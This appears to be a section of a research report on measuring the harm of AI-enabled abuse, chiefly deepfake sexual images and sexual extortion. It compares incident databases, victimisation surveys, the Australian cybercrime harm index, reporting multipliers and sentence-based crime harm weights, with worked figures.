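In sexual extortion, an offender threatens to share sexual images of a victim unless the victim pays, sends more images or does something else the offender wants. Offenders used to need a real image, usually one the victim had been tricked into sending, but they can now make a fake one with AI. NCMEC describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude photo and the offender made a fake one to blackmail them with.

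It is not clear how common this is. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financially motivated sexual extortion of children in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024, but these include cases with real images and cases with no image. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a study of earlier reports in which 11% of the cases with identifiable tactics involved fabricated images. If the same share held in 2025, there would be about 5,500 such reports. The share may well have risen because the tools have improved, and many of the reports do not reveal the offender's tactics.

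The victims differ from those of most image abuse. Boys aged 14 to 17 make up 98% of victims in the financially motivated cases handled by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), according to a summary by CEOP Education, a UK child-protection programme. Assessors who assumed that all AI sexual abuse targets women and girls would miss these boys.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues review studies in which young victims of sexual extortion experienced shame, helplessness, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and difficulty trusting others, and note that researchers have linked some cases to self-harm and suicide. Most of this research concerns extortion in general. Applying it to fake images is reasonable because the threat of exposure is the same, but nobody has shown that the effects are equally strong.

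### Harassment and impersonation

Harassers can use AI to fake a victim's speech as well as to alter images of their body. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), includes cases in which offenders damaged the reputations of public figures and private individuals by making fake recordings of them saying offensive things. A victim may lose friends or a job without losing any money to the offender.

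Sexual images can also serve as harassment. A Grok user who posts an altered picture beneath a woman's own post makes sure she and her followers see it. Targets in the Grok episode included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. The *International AI Safety Report* describes abusers using sexual deepfakes against their partners, and NCMEC warns of classmates using them for bullying. These uses overlap with intimate image abuse, so an assessor who counts the two categories separately needs to avoid counting the same victim twice.

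The evidence on scale is much weaker here than for sexual images. Researchers have surveyed people about online harassment for years, but victims often can't tell whether a stranger wrote an abusive message or generated it with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a survey of 1,403 UK adults in which women were more likely than men to fear becoming the target of a deepfake. This fear is itself a harm, even to people who never become victims, but the survey did not measure how often the abuse happens.

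### What is known about the effects on victims

Most research on the effects of image abuse concerns real images, or real and fake ones together. When Umbach and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience of any type of image abuse, 61% reported at least one harm and 33% reported harm to their mental health. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say that the offender had also abused them in other ways. Researchers cited by Fontana and colleagues interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and found isolation, broken relationships and a lasting sense of threat.

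Not everyone suffers serious harm. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened or found it funny. The questionnaire had no option for "no impact", but people reported no impact in about three quarters of the 274 written answers that the researchers coded under "other". Some of them explained that nobody else had ever seen the image. An assessor who assumed that all 8% of adults with an altered image were affected as badly as the worst-affected victims would greatly overstate the total harm.

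Much less is known about AI-made images on their own. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 84% of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict. The survey question measured opinion, and most respondents had not been victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that victims describe humiliation, anxiety, a sense of violation and a loss of control over their own image, even when the whole picture is fake. The researchers cannot yet say whether victims of AI-made material develop different patterns of trauma from other victims.

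The evidence is stronger for people who were sexually abused as children. Researchers have long associated the circulation of real abuse images with post-traumatic symptoms, shame and self-blame. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider these effects almost certain to continue when offenders use AI to multiply the images or make them more violent. They add that fabricated scenes might also distort survivors' memories of the abuse.

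An assessor therefore has to take the value of h for a sexual deepfake from studies of real images. That value could be too high, because a victim of a deepfake can say that the picture is fake. It could also be too low, because an offender can make the picture as degrading as they like and many viewers will not believe the denial. The Adelaide victim said that knowing the images were fake did not make them less painful, but one person's experience does not establish the average effect.

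Other people's reactions can add to the harm. Common Sense Media describes a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making AI nudes of her and her friends. A count of images or a measure of distress would not include her expulsion. Fear of blame also keeps people silent. About 31% of victims in the survey by Umbach and colleagues had told nobody. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 US minors, one in five of those who had had a sexual interaction online had not told anyone.

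The same survey shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of one offence. Among teenagers who had made or shared deepfake nudes or faced sexual extortion, 67% had also had other sexual interactions online, often unwanted requests for nudes. If such a teenager is anxious, a researcher cannot assume the deepfake is the cause. The survey also groups people who made deepfakes with victims of extortion, so it cannot give a separate rate for either.

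### Why incident records do not measure prevalence

Some researchers study harm through databases of AI incidents, which mostly draw on news reports. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and assigned up to two harms to each. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. A company that studies only its own users when assessing misuse will not find these victims.

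The counts for particular harms are less informative. Li and colleagues recorded 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 52 of financial loss, 46 of sexualisation, 12 of harassment and 5 of emotional distress. The low count for distress does not show that generative AI rarely distresses people, because when an incident involved more than two harms, the coders chose the two they considered most severe. They could therefore count a deepfake of a woman as sexualisation but not as distress. The impersonation cases also include frauds against companies, so the 108 is not a count of non-financial harm.

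Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assigned one main type of individual harm to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. The harm was psychological in 409 cases and financial in only 9. These figures support the view that money is a poor measure of the harm AI does to children, although children also have little money to lose.

The 409 cases of psychological harm include many that did not involve misuse. The most common types were addiction or compulsive use (79), self-harm (69) and declining health (66), which often involve chatbots or social media feeds working as their makers intended. Malicious use was the main cause of only 228 of all 1,331 incidents. The 409 cases also leave out most of the sexual offences, because Jiao and colleagues placed sexualisation (316 cases) and sexual exploitation (131) under harm to dignity. They classified a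 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils made fake nudes of their classmates, the same way because the harm lay in how others saw the girls. Using the count of psychological harm to measure deepfake abuse would therefore miss nearly all of it.

A more basic problem with using either dataset to estimate how often an offence happens is that journalists write about events that are new, shocking or easy to document. A private image that one pupil shows another is none of these. A record can also cover one victim or many. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) is a single entry about an episode with millions of images, and the fake graduation photo in Adelaide would also be a single entry.

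The choice of database also matters. Jiao and colleagues took 86% of their incidents from the OECD's monitor. Li and colleagues excluded it because it is compiled automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident. If the number of entries doubled next year, that could reflect more abuse, more press coverage or a change in the software. Incident records are good for discovering kinds of harm that nobody thought to ask about, but estimating N requires a survey or a sample of an AI system's output.

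### Images without an identifiable victim, and victims who never find out

Some AI-generated abuse material depicts a child who does not exist. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject, for today's AI-generated material, the argument that fictional material might harm nobody and might even prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children an alternative. Philosophers such as Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri made this argument before the current image models existed.

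They reply in part that real children are often involved. Investigators found links to abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. Offenders also often want images of a particular child. They further argue that the material may lead some users to more extreme images or to contact with children. In one study of people who used abuse material, those who used it more often were more likely to have sought contact.

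That study cannot show which caused which, since a stronger sexual interest in children could lead to both. The evidence that pornography reduces offending is no stronger. Some studies found fewer sexual offences in places and periods where pornography was easier to get, but many other things changed at the same time. It is therefore uncertain whether synthetic material increases or reduces abuse, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the risks clearly outweigh any speculative benefit. They do not rule out research on strictly controlled material that neither depicts real children nor derives from images of them.

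The burden on police does not depend on how that question is resolved. When an image looks real, officers have to find out whether a child is in danger, and the time they spend looking for children who do not exist delays the search for real victims. Companies do little to help identify AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had labelled only about 11,000. An assessor could measure this harm in investigators' hours or in delays to rescues instead of victims per image.

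A real person shown in the image may never learn of it. She then feels no distress, so the harm is zero on a symptom-based measure, and she cannot report it in a survey. Most people would still say that the offender has wronged her. UNICEF takes this position for children, stating that a child is directly victimised whenever someone uses their image or identity. On this view, the image harms the person's dignity and control over their own body as soon as someone makes it.

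An assessor can accept that view and still give such cases less weight than those in which the victim finds out, loses friends and stops going to school. The image can also surface years later, which is a practical reason not to set the weight at zero. The share of victims who find out probably varies by tool. Grok published its images in a thread where the victim could easily see them, whereas an app that runs on a phone leaves no public trace. Surveys are therefore likely to miss more of the victims of private tools, and a comparison based on known victims would make those tools look safer than they are.

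## Asking victims: surveys and harm scores

In a victimisation survey, people sampled from the population report which offences they have suffered and how these affected them. These surveys provide the most direct evidence on h, the average harm per offence, because they can cover lost sleep as well as lost money. The Australian Institute of Criminology has used survey answers to give each type of cybercrime a harm score.

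### From answers to national figures

Researchers first choose whom to ask. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales question people aged 16 and over in a sample of households, mostly face to face. The Australian Cybercrime Survey uses online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires for a small reward. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports the answers of 10,593 adults. The polling company invited panel members until it had enough people of each age, gender and region. It then gave more weight to the answers of groups that such panels tend to miss, such as people who seldom use the internet.

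Surveys use screening questions to identify victims. Many people do not know what counts as ransomware or phishing, so the Australian questionnaire describes symptoms, such as files that go missing or a bill for something the person never ordered. This picks up victims who do not know the terms, but also people who may not be victims. One malware item is a device that "slowed down and acted strangely", which can also happen as a device ages. Suspected malware affected 17.6% of respondents in 2025, so it contributes substantially to the headline finding that 45.5% had been victims of cybercrime in the past year.

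Definitions matter just as much. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) estimated that 3.0 million American adults were victims of fraud in a year. *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) estimated 4.2 million frauds in a much smaller population. Much of the difference probably comes from classification. About 2.4 million of the 4.2 million were bank and credit account frauds, and US surveys classify the misuse of a card or bank account as identity theft.

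Victims then answer questions about the effects, and researchers scale the results to the population:

people harmed = population × share who were victims × share of victims who report the harm

Teunissen, Voce and Smith (2021), in *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals*, used the first two terms. In their 2019 survey of 11,840 adults, 14% had been victims of "pure" cybercrime in the past year, which they scaled up to 2.8 million Australians. The same can be done for distress. In the 2025 survey, 9.8% of victims, or about 4.5% of all respondents, reported mental or emotional distress, which would be roughly 900,000 people in a country of some 20 million adults. Voce and Morgan caution against scaling up to the population in this way, because nobody can tell how well a panel of volunteers represents everyone else.

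### What three national surveys ask about distress

The National Crime Victimization Survey, a US counterpart to the Crime Survey and the Australian survey, includes a supplement on identity theft. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published the supplement's 2021 results in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023). The three surveys produce very different figures for distress, largely because their questions differ.

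| Survey | Offences | What it asks about distress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime Survey for England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Fraud | Whether the incident affected the victim emotionally, and in what way | 71% of incidents |
| US National Crime Victimization Survey, 2021 | Identity theft | How much emotional distress the victim felt | 10% of victims severely distressed |
| Australian Cybercrime Survey, 2025 | All cybercrime in the survey | Whether the victim experienced mental or emotional distress, as one item in a list of 35 harms | 9.8% of victims |

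An assessor who used the English figure would count about seven times as many distressed victims as one who used either of the others. But three quarters of the emotional reactions in the English survey included annoyance, and only 23% (about 16% of all frauds) included a loss of confidence or a feeling of vulnerability. When interviewers asked about non-emotional effects, 40% of frauds had none.

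The US question is the most useful for estimating h because it grades how bad the distress was, whereas a yes-or-no question gives the same weight to a bad week and a breakdown. None of the three results shows how long the distress lasted, which an assessor would need to know to convert it into lost years of healthy life (covered in a later section).

The Australian questions also cover a whole year of cybercrime. Someone whose account was hacked in March and who was harassed by a stalker in June gives one set of answers about both. In 2025, 44.3% of victims had suffered at least two types of cybercrime. To compare offences, Voce and Morgan include only victims of a single type, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes many of the people who suffered most. Among victims of one type, 31.0% reported practical problems, compared with 67.7% of victims of all four.

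### The Australian harm index

*Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime* (Voce and Morgan, 2025) uses the 2023 survey to score 17 common types of cybercrime, though its appendix lists 18 categories. Most crime harm indices take their weights from prison sentences, the subject of the next section, but this one uses victims' reports on 34 possible harms. The 2025 version of the list has one more item, and its results show what the five areas cover.

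| Area | Number of harms | Victims reporting any of them | Most common harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 12 | 40.3% | Finding it harder to know which information to trust online (16.2%) |
| Social | 6 | 26.1% | Embarrassment (14.3%) |
| Health | 7 | 19.5% | Mental or emotional distress (9.8%) |
| Financial | 8 | 17.1% | More financial stress (5.4%) |
| Legal | 2 | 2.4% | Trouble with the police (1.3%) |

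Each score combines how many victims of an offence report a harm and how severe that harm is. A simple version of the idea, which leaves out the details of the institute's method, is:

harm score = sum over all harms of (share of victims with the harm × severity of the harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of stalking victims lose sleep and that lost sleep has a severity of 3. Lost sleep then adds 1.2 to the score for stalking. If 5% have to move house, with a severity of 8, that adds another 0.4. The score is in points rather than dollars, but it still includes some financial harm because several of the items concern money. An assessor who added the index to a total of financial losses would count some losses twice.

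The ranking differs greatly from one by dollar losses. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Inquiry into the capability of law enforcement to respond to cybercrime* (2025), a submission to parliament, places stalking, harassment, and stealing or sharing someone's images or personal information without consent among the most harmful types. Among crimes committed for profit, remote access scams and online shopping scams rank highest. In a remote access scam, a caller who claims to be from a phone or computer company persuades the victim to hand over control of their computer. Investment fraud, which dominates the FBI's loss figures, is not in the top two.

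The numbers of victims behind some of these scores are small, as the appendix by Voce and Morgan shows.

| Type of cybercrime | Victims used for the index |
|---|---|
| Compromise of financial accounts | 914 |
| Unsolicited sexual content | 489 |
| Impersonation | 235 |
| Extortion or harassment involving images or videos | 119 |
| Online shopping scams | 115 |
| Stealing or sharing content without consent | 51 |
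| Stalking and harassment | 45 |
| Remote access scams | 24 |
| Ransomware | 20 |
| Investment and betting scams | 19 |

If 5 of 20 ransomware victims reported distress, the sample rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Investment scams could therefore rank low just because of which 19 people happened to answer.

The index is even less informative about deepfakes. Only seven respondents said that someone had made fake videos or photos of them, and the index places them under impersonation. Most of the other 228 or so people in that category had found a hacked social media account or a fake profile in their name, so the impersonation score mainly reflects those events. An assessor who applied it to sexual deepfakes would be relying on a group in which about 3% had experienced a deepfake of any kind. The score for stealing or sharing content without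 consent may be a closer match, but it covers both 16 people whose sensitive or intimate images were shared and 36 whose other personal information was stolen and used.

Rankings can reverse depending on how finely researchers divide the offences. When Voce and Morgan compared four broad types in the 2025 survey, victims of fraud and scams were more likely than victims of online abuse to report practical, social, health and financial harms. Yet stalking and image abuse, both forms of online abuse, are near the top of the index. The broad category includes many milder incidents: unsolicited sexual messages account for about 40% of the online abuse victims behind the index, and stalking for about 4%. The broad comparison also counts only whether a harm occurred, while the index allows for its severity.

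### Most of the harm falls on a few victims

10.9% of victims bore 57.7% of the harm. On average, these victims suffered about 11 times as much harm as other victims. The Australian Institute of Criminology attributes much of this concentration to people who experienced several types of cybercrime in the same year.

That is a problem for any method that gives each offence a fixed harm weight. An average weight works well enough if new offences affect the same mix of people as existing ones. But if an image generator mainly gives stalkers and abusive partners another way to hurt their victims, the new offences will affect people who are already suffering badly. A deepfake might then do more harm than average because the victim has no respite, or less because it adds little to the harm already done. The index cannot show which is the case.

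To validate the scores, Voce and Morgan compared them with victims' reporting. Higher scores were strongly associated with a greater likelihood of reporting to the police or to ReportCyber, Australia's online portal for cybercrime reports. This is a sensible check because, in research on crime in general, the seriousness of the harm is the strongest predictor of reporting.

The check supports the claim that people with high scores are worse off than people with low ones. But an assessor who multiplies scores by numbers of offences must also assume that a score of 20 represents twice as much harm as a score of 10, which the check does not establish. Victims also report for reasons other than suffering. Half of the Australian fraud victims who sought help did so to get their money back or get compensation. Shame discourages reporting, so reporting is probably least reliable as a guide to harm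 in offences such as sexual extortion.

### Whether distress rises with financial loss

Studies that measure financial loss and distress in the same people find a connection, but not one close enough for assessors to ignore distress when comparing offences. They could ignore it if distress rose in proportion to loss, because the offences with the largest losses would then also cause the most distress.

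For *Invisible Harms*, Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues (2026) surveyed fraud victims who had been in contact with two English police forces. The 311 respondents reported an average of 8.4 health symptoms each, including difficulty sleeping (44.7%), depression (17.9%) and panic attacks (8.0%). Those whose finances were more affected by the fraud had more symptoms. The researchers also analysed the Crime Survey for England and Wales and found that victims who lost more money reported more emotional reactions.

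However, some people who lost little or nothing suffered badly and struggled to recover. In interviews, victims often said they blamed themselves, which led to shame and kept some from telling even close relatives. Skidmore and colleagues single out frauds that exploit a relationship, including romance fraud, as especially harmful because the offender spends a long time building trust. A victim of romance fraud loses savings, which appear on a bank statement, and also a person they cared about, which does not. With only 16 victim interviews, the study cannot show how much of the distress comes from each loss.

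The Australian index provides a larger comparison. According to Voce and Morgan, 82% of victims lost no money in their most recent incident, and these people bore 71% of the harm. Victims who lost money were therefore almost twice as badly affected, on average, as those who didn't. But so many more victims lost no money that counting only dollars would miss most of the harm. The two figures don't match perfectly, because the harm figure covers a whole year and some of the 82% may have lost money in an earlier incident.

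Reimbursement also means that fraud can upset victims without leaving them out of pocket. About 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales involved a loss, and banks or others repaid the victim in full in 2.1 million of these. About 21% of frauds therefore left the victim out of pocket, while 71% had some emotional effect. Even if everyone left out of pocket was upset, about half of all frauds upset someone who had no lasting loss, though often the victim was only annoyed.

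The US data on identity theft also show the reverse. In 2021, 59% of victims lost money but only 10% were severely distressed, so more than four in five of those who lost money did not suffer severe distress. The rate of severe distress varied by type of theft. In 2018, it was 7% when the thief misused one type of existing account, 15% when the thief opened a new account, and 17% when the thief misused the victim's personal information in other ways, according to L'Observateur's *New report released shows 23 million victims to identity theft*.

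The time victims spend dealing with identity theft may affect their distress more than the money they lose. Claims Journal's *Statistics Indicate 1 in 14 Fell Prey to Identity Theft in 2012* (2013) reports that 47% of victims who spent six months or more resolving the resulting problems were severely distressed, compared with 4% of those who spent a day or less. Larger thefts probably take longer to resolve, so the amount stolen may explain part of this gap.

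Average losses are also an unreliable basis for inferring anything else. Among Australians who lost or spent money because of cybercrime in 2025, the mean loss after recoveries was A$4,214 for online abuse and A$3,022 for fraud and scams, which makes online abuse look costlier. The medians were A$300 and A$180. One victim of online abuse reported spending A$1 million on the consequences, which probably accounts for most of that group's mean.

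### Reporting multipliers

Assessors often have police figures for an offence but no survey of it. They can estimate the total using a reporting multiplier, the number of offences that take place for each one the police record. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) calculate multipliers for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*.

| Offence in England and Wales | Estimated total, 2019 to 2020 | Offences per recorded offence |
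|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3,675,000 | About 12 |
| Sexual offences other than rape | 1,881,180 | About 18 |
| Cybercrime (viruses and hacking) | 876,000 | About 33 |

In their worked example, the police record 50,000 robberies a year and the multiplier is 4, so the true number is 200,000. A policy that cuts robbery by 5% then prevents 10,000 robberies rather than 2,500. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that increases an offence. Without multipliers, an assessor would understate an increase in hacking far more than an increase in fraud.

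The Australian Institute of Criminology calculates its multipliers differently, by dividing 1 by the share of victims who say they made a report. In 2024, 12.5% of fraud and scam victims reported, giving a multiplier of 8. For malware, the share was 9.5%, giving 10.5. A year later, only 7.0% of malware victims reported, which raised the multiplier to about 14. An assessor who kept using 10.5 would mistake the fall in reports for a decline in malware.

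The multiplier also depends on the method used to calculate it. Skidmore and colleagues cite official data showing that 14% of fraud victims in England and Wales reported to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. The Australian method would turn that into a multiplier of about 7. Dividing the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 by the 299,046 that Action Fraud recorded gives 14. The periods may not match exactly, and one person may suffer several frauds but make a single report. Even so, an estimate that depends on a multiplier could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

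A multiplier corrects the number of offences but not their severity. Australian victims who sought help from the police or ReportCyber over identity crime lost a median of A$700, compared with A$300 for those who did not. Distress probably differs in the same way. Of the respondents in the study by Skidmore and colleagues, all of whom had been in contact with the police, 44.7% had trouble sleeping, compared with 7.8% of all victims in the 2025 Australian survey. The two groups suffered different offences, so reporting explains only part of the gap. Still, an assessor who multiplied recorded frauds by 12 and assumed that every victim was as distressed as those who went to the police would greatly exaggerate the harm.

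However, unreported offences are not always minor. Australians who did not report most often said that they could deal with the problem themselves or did not think it was serious, but others did not know where to report it. The National Academies panel cites US officials' view that victims have little incentive to report when it is unclear who can help. If victims don't report because of shame, the unreported cases could be as bad as the reported ones or worse. The multiplier of 18 covers a wide range of sexual offences in a year before today's image generators existed, so there is no strong reason to expect it to fit sexual deepfakes.

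### Children, unaware victims and memory

The Australian survey covers only adults and deliberately leaves out the online sexual exploitation of children. The Crime Survey's main interviews start at age 16. Both surveys therefore miss most of the children who suffer sexual extortion or deepfake abuse. Separate surveys fill some of the gap, such as UNICEF's on deepfakes and a national survey of adolescents about sexual extortion by the Australian Institute of Criminology. But the harm index was built from adults' answers, and an assessor who applied its scores to children would have to assume that a 13-year-old reacts as an adult does. (Losing a job is one of the harms on the list; leaving school is not.)

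Victims of identity theft, like victims of private deepfakes, can be unaware of it for some time. Voce and Morgan also acknowledge that shame may have kept some respondents from disclosing what happened.

The Crime Survey asks about the previous 12 months, and people forget minor incidents or include serious ones from before that period. They may also remember the distress as milder or worse than it was. Skidmore and colleagues questioned people much sooner after the fraud, which reduced forgetting but meant that many victims answered before they had time to recover.

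### Who chooses to answer

In 2025, 4.6% of the 122,546 invitations sent to the largest Australian panel led to a completed survey. This understates people's willingness to take part, since most never opened the invitation and the company stopped once its quotas were full. Among eligible people who opened the invitation, 64.6% finished the survey. Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Victims may be keener than others to answer questions about cybercrime, but Voce and Morgan cite evidence that volunteers tend to report fewer health problems. People with a disability were also under-represented (11.8% of the sample, compared with 17.7% of the population), and in Australia they are more likely than others to become victims.

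The risk is greater in the English study of fraud victims, where 311 of the 3,424 people contacted (9.1%) took part. Of those who took part, 92% had at least one health symptom. The true rate among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the non-participants had symptoms, to 99%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate can't be determined from the survey alone.

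An older online survey of 600 self-described fraud victims has a similar weakness. Financial Advisor's *Fraud victims experience emotional costs in addition to financial costs, research finds* reports that 50% had experienced severe stress and 35% depression. People who think of themselves as fraud victims are likely to be those the fraud affected most, whereas the Crime Survey also includes people who had half forgotten a refunded card payment.

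### How much distress the offence caused

These surveys all ask victims how the offence affected them and rely on their judgement, without comparing them with similar people who were not victims. Someone who was already anxious may blame the fraud for sleepless nights that would have happened anyway, or may blame old troubles for problems that the fraud made worse.

Prior health is a particular concern because it affects both who becomes a victim and how victims feel. Disabled people in England and Wales have higher odds of being defrauded, even after statisticians adjust for age, income and other factors. Skidmore and colleagues found that existing physical or mental illness could worsen the effects of fraud. Simply comparing victims with everyone else would therefore exaggerate the harm, because victims would have been in worse health on average even without the crime.

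An assessor should subtract only the distress that would have existed without the offence, and should not discount a victim's suffering because they were already unwell. If a fraud turns mild anxiety into panic attacks, the fraud caused the panic attacks, even though it might have barely affected a healthier person.

The best way to find that amount is to question the same people before and after they become victims. The Australian survey follows about 3,000 people over time, mainly to study repeat victimisation. If researchers asked all of them about sleep and anxiety each year, they could compare the change among new victims with the change among everyone else. The group would include enough new victims of common offences such as account fraud for a useful comparison. It probably would not include enough victims of sexual deepfakes, because the much larger sample behind the harm index contained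 only seven victims of any kind of deepfake.

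## Weighting offences by punishment or public judgement

Courts decide how serious an offence is every time they pass a sentence. Most crime harm indices use those decisions as harm weights, so that a murder counts for more than a stolen bicycle:

total harm = sum over all offence types of (number of offences × harm weight)

The Australian index in the previous section has the same form, but its weights come from victims. Weights based on punishment need no survey.

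### The Cambridge index

*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) weights offences using the official sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. A guideline sets a starting point, which the court raises or lowers to fit the case. The weight is the starting point in days of imprisonment for an adult with no previous convictions. Homicide starts at 15 years, so its weight is 15 × 365 = 5,475.

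Many offences start with a fine or a community order, which usually means unpaid work. The researchers convert these into days of work.

| Starting point | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fine (Band A, B or C) | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Community order (low, medium or high level) | 5, 10 or 19 |
| 26 weeks in prison | 182 |
| 1 year in prison | 365 |
| 15 years in prison (homicide) | 5,475 |

Each fine's score was originally the number of whole days someone on the minimum wage would have to work to pay it. The minimum wage has since risen, but the February 2026 version keeps the old scores. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that one way of updating the scores would give 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4. The largest fine would then score about the same as a community order, a more serious penalty.

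A weighted harm total can rise while the number of offences falls. *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity* (Ashby, 2017) lists Cambridge weights of 10 for most fraud and 365 for blackmail, which includes threatening to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. Suppose a town has 1,000 frauds and 20 cases of blackmail one year, then 800 and 40 the next. The number of offences falls from 1,020 to 840, but the weighted total rises from 17,300 to 22,600.

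| | Offences | Harm total |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 | (1,000 × 10) + (20 × 365) = 17,300 |
| Second year | 800 + 40 = 840 | (800 × 10) + (40 × 365) = 22,600 |

The number of offences falls by 18%, but the harm total rises by 31%.

### Average sentences can reverse the ranking

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses the sentences that courts actually pass for its Crime Severity Score. ONS (2016) calculates each weight as follows:

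weight = (share of offenders jailed × average days in prison) + (share given community orders × equivalent days) + (share fined × equivalent days)

Of the people sentenced for shoplifting between 2011 and 2015, 19% went to prison for an average of 56 days. Another 24% received community orders, which ONS treats as equal to 8 days in prison, and 17% paid fines equal to about one day. Averaged over everyone sentenced, this gives a weight of 13, whereas the Cambridge weight is 2.

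The remaining 40% or so of offenders received other outcomes, such as suspended sentences and discharges. ONS leaves these outcomes out of the sum but still counts the offenders in the total, which lowers the weight. If English courts usually suspended the sentences of people who made sexual deepfakes, the weight for that offence would be low however much the victims suffered.

Statistics Canada's Crime Severity Index also weights offences by actual sentences. For each offence, it multiplies the share of convicted offenders who go to prison by the average length of their prison sentences.

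Ashby compared the Cambridge and ONS weights for 120 categories of offence. The weights below date from 2017, and some guidelines have changed since then.

| Offence | Cambridge weight | ONS weight |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, manslaughter and infanticide | 5,475 | 7,979 |
| Sexual grooming | 548 | 496 |
| Blackmail | 365 | 803 |
| Obscene publications, including indecent images of children | 91 | 155 |
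| Stalking | 42 | 51 |
| Burglary of a home | 19 | 438 |
| Harassment | 10 | 39 |
| Exposure and voyeurism | 10 | 41 |
| Fraud, excluding cards, cheques and online bank accounts | 10 | 224 |

A case of stalking counts for about four times as much as a fraud on the Cambridge index, but about a quarter as much on the ONS index. An assessor comparing a model that helps stalkers with one that helps fraudsters could therefore reach opposite conclusions by switching index.

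The choice of weights also matters in the invented town. With ONS weights, the town's total falls by 12%, from 240,060 to 211,320, because the decline in fraud now outweighs the increase in blackmail.

Differences of this size also appear in national data. Ashby found that rape accounted for 36% of all harm from recorded crime on the Cambridge index and 20% on the ONS index. For home burglary, the figures were 2% and 16%.

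Part of the explanation is that only some offences reach court. The Police Foundation (2017), a UK think tank, points out that police may investigate and prosecute unusually severe frauds, which would make the ONS weight too high for fraud as a whole. Sentencing guidelines avoid this problem but can produce other odd results. Their starting point for robbery is 18 times that for burglary, while actual sentences for robbery are only about 1.7 times as severe.

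ONS also warns that its weights are meant for calculating a total, not for comparing individual offences. The severity score is mainly intended to help analysts understand crime in an area and the demand on police. In Suffolk, for example, the number of offences per person fell by 17% between 2003 and 2016 while the severity score rose by 12%, though better recording of crime probably explains part of the rise. Nationally, the weighted and unweighted trends were so similar that the score added little. The weights would matter more if an AI model changed the mix of offences, but assessing that change would require comparing individual offences, which ONS advises against.

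### Legal limits, expert panels and public ratings

Countries without sentencing guidelines need another source of weights for offences. In *Designing the Swedish Crime Harm Index*, Kärrholm, Neyroud and Smaaland (2020) compared five options: a panel of judges, the legal maximum sentence, the legal minimum, the average of those two, and the average sentence courts had recently imposed. They chose the last, partly because it separated serious offences from minor ones most clearly.

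Legal maximums are a crude measure because they have to cover the worst case of each offence. In England and Wales the maximum for fraud is ten years, whether the offender takes £50 or £5 million. The maximum for the basic offence of sharing an intimate image without consent is six months, according to *Sharing images without consent* by the law firm Richard Nelson LLP. Weighting by maximums would make any fraud count 20 times as much as any basic image-sharing offence.

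Adding up weighted offences requires the ratios between the weights to be right, as well as their order. A wide gap between serious and minor offences does not prove that the ratios are right. The Cambridge weights also differ greatly, yet they imply that 15 cases of blackmail do as much harm as one homicide. Most people would agree that homicide is worse, but few would accept that ratio.

Researchers can instead ask the public how serious crimes are relative to one another. In 1964, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an index based on Americans' ratings of seriousness, and Wolfgang and colleagues updated it in 1985. For the later version, interviewers gave the theft of a parked bicycle a score of 10 and asked people to score other crimes in proportion, so a crime that seemed 20 times as bad would score 200.

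Public ratings have a clear advantage for AI misuse, because people can rate an offence before any court has sentenced anyone for it. Researchers could ask people to rate a fake nude image that a classmate shares with a whole school, and another that only its maker sees. They could also include cases where the victim never finds out, which surveys of victims miss.

Most raters have not experienced the offence, so they may judge how wicked it is instead of how much it hurts. Small changes in the description could also change their answers. ONS considered using public perceptions but decided against it. Ashby also rules out individual perceptions as the basis for an index, because analysts in different places must be able to reproduce one another's results. A single national survey with fixed descriptions would largely meet that objection. Ashby does recommend checking sentence-based weights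 against public opinion.

### Fraud guidelines bring money back in

Weighting fraud by punishment still depends on money, because the Sentencing Council's *Fraud* guideline sorts cases into five categories of harm by the amount the offender took or tried to take. Within each category, the starting point for the sentence depends on culpability, meaning how much the offender is to blame. The following table converts the starting points into Cambridge weights.

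| Loss on which the starting point is based | High culpability | Medium culpability | Lesser culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,500 | 252 | 10 | 2 |
| £12,500 | 548 | 182 | 10 |
| £50,000 | 1,095 | 548 | 182 |
| £300,000 | 1,825 | 1,095 | 548 |
| £1 million | 2,555 | 1,825 | 1,095 |

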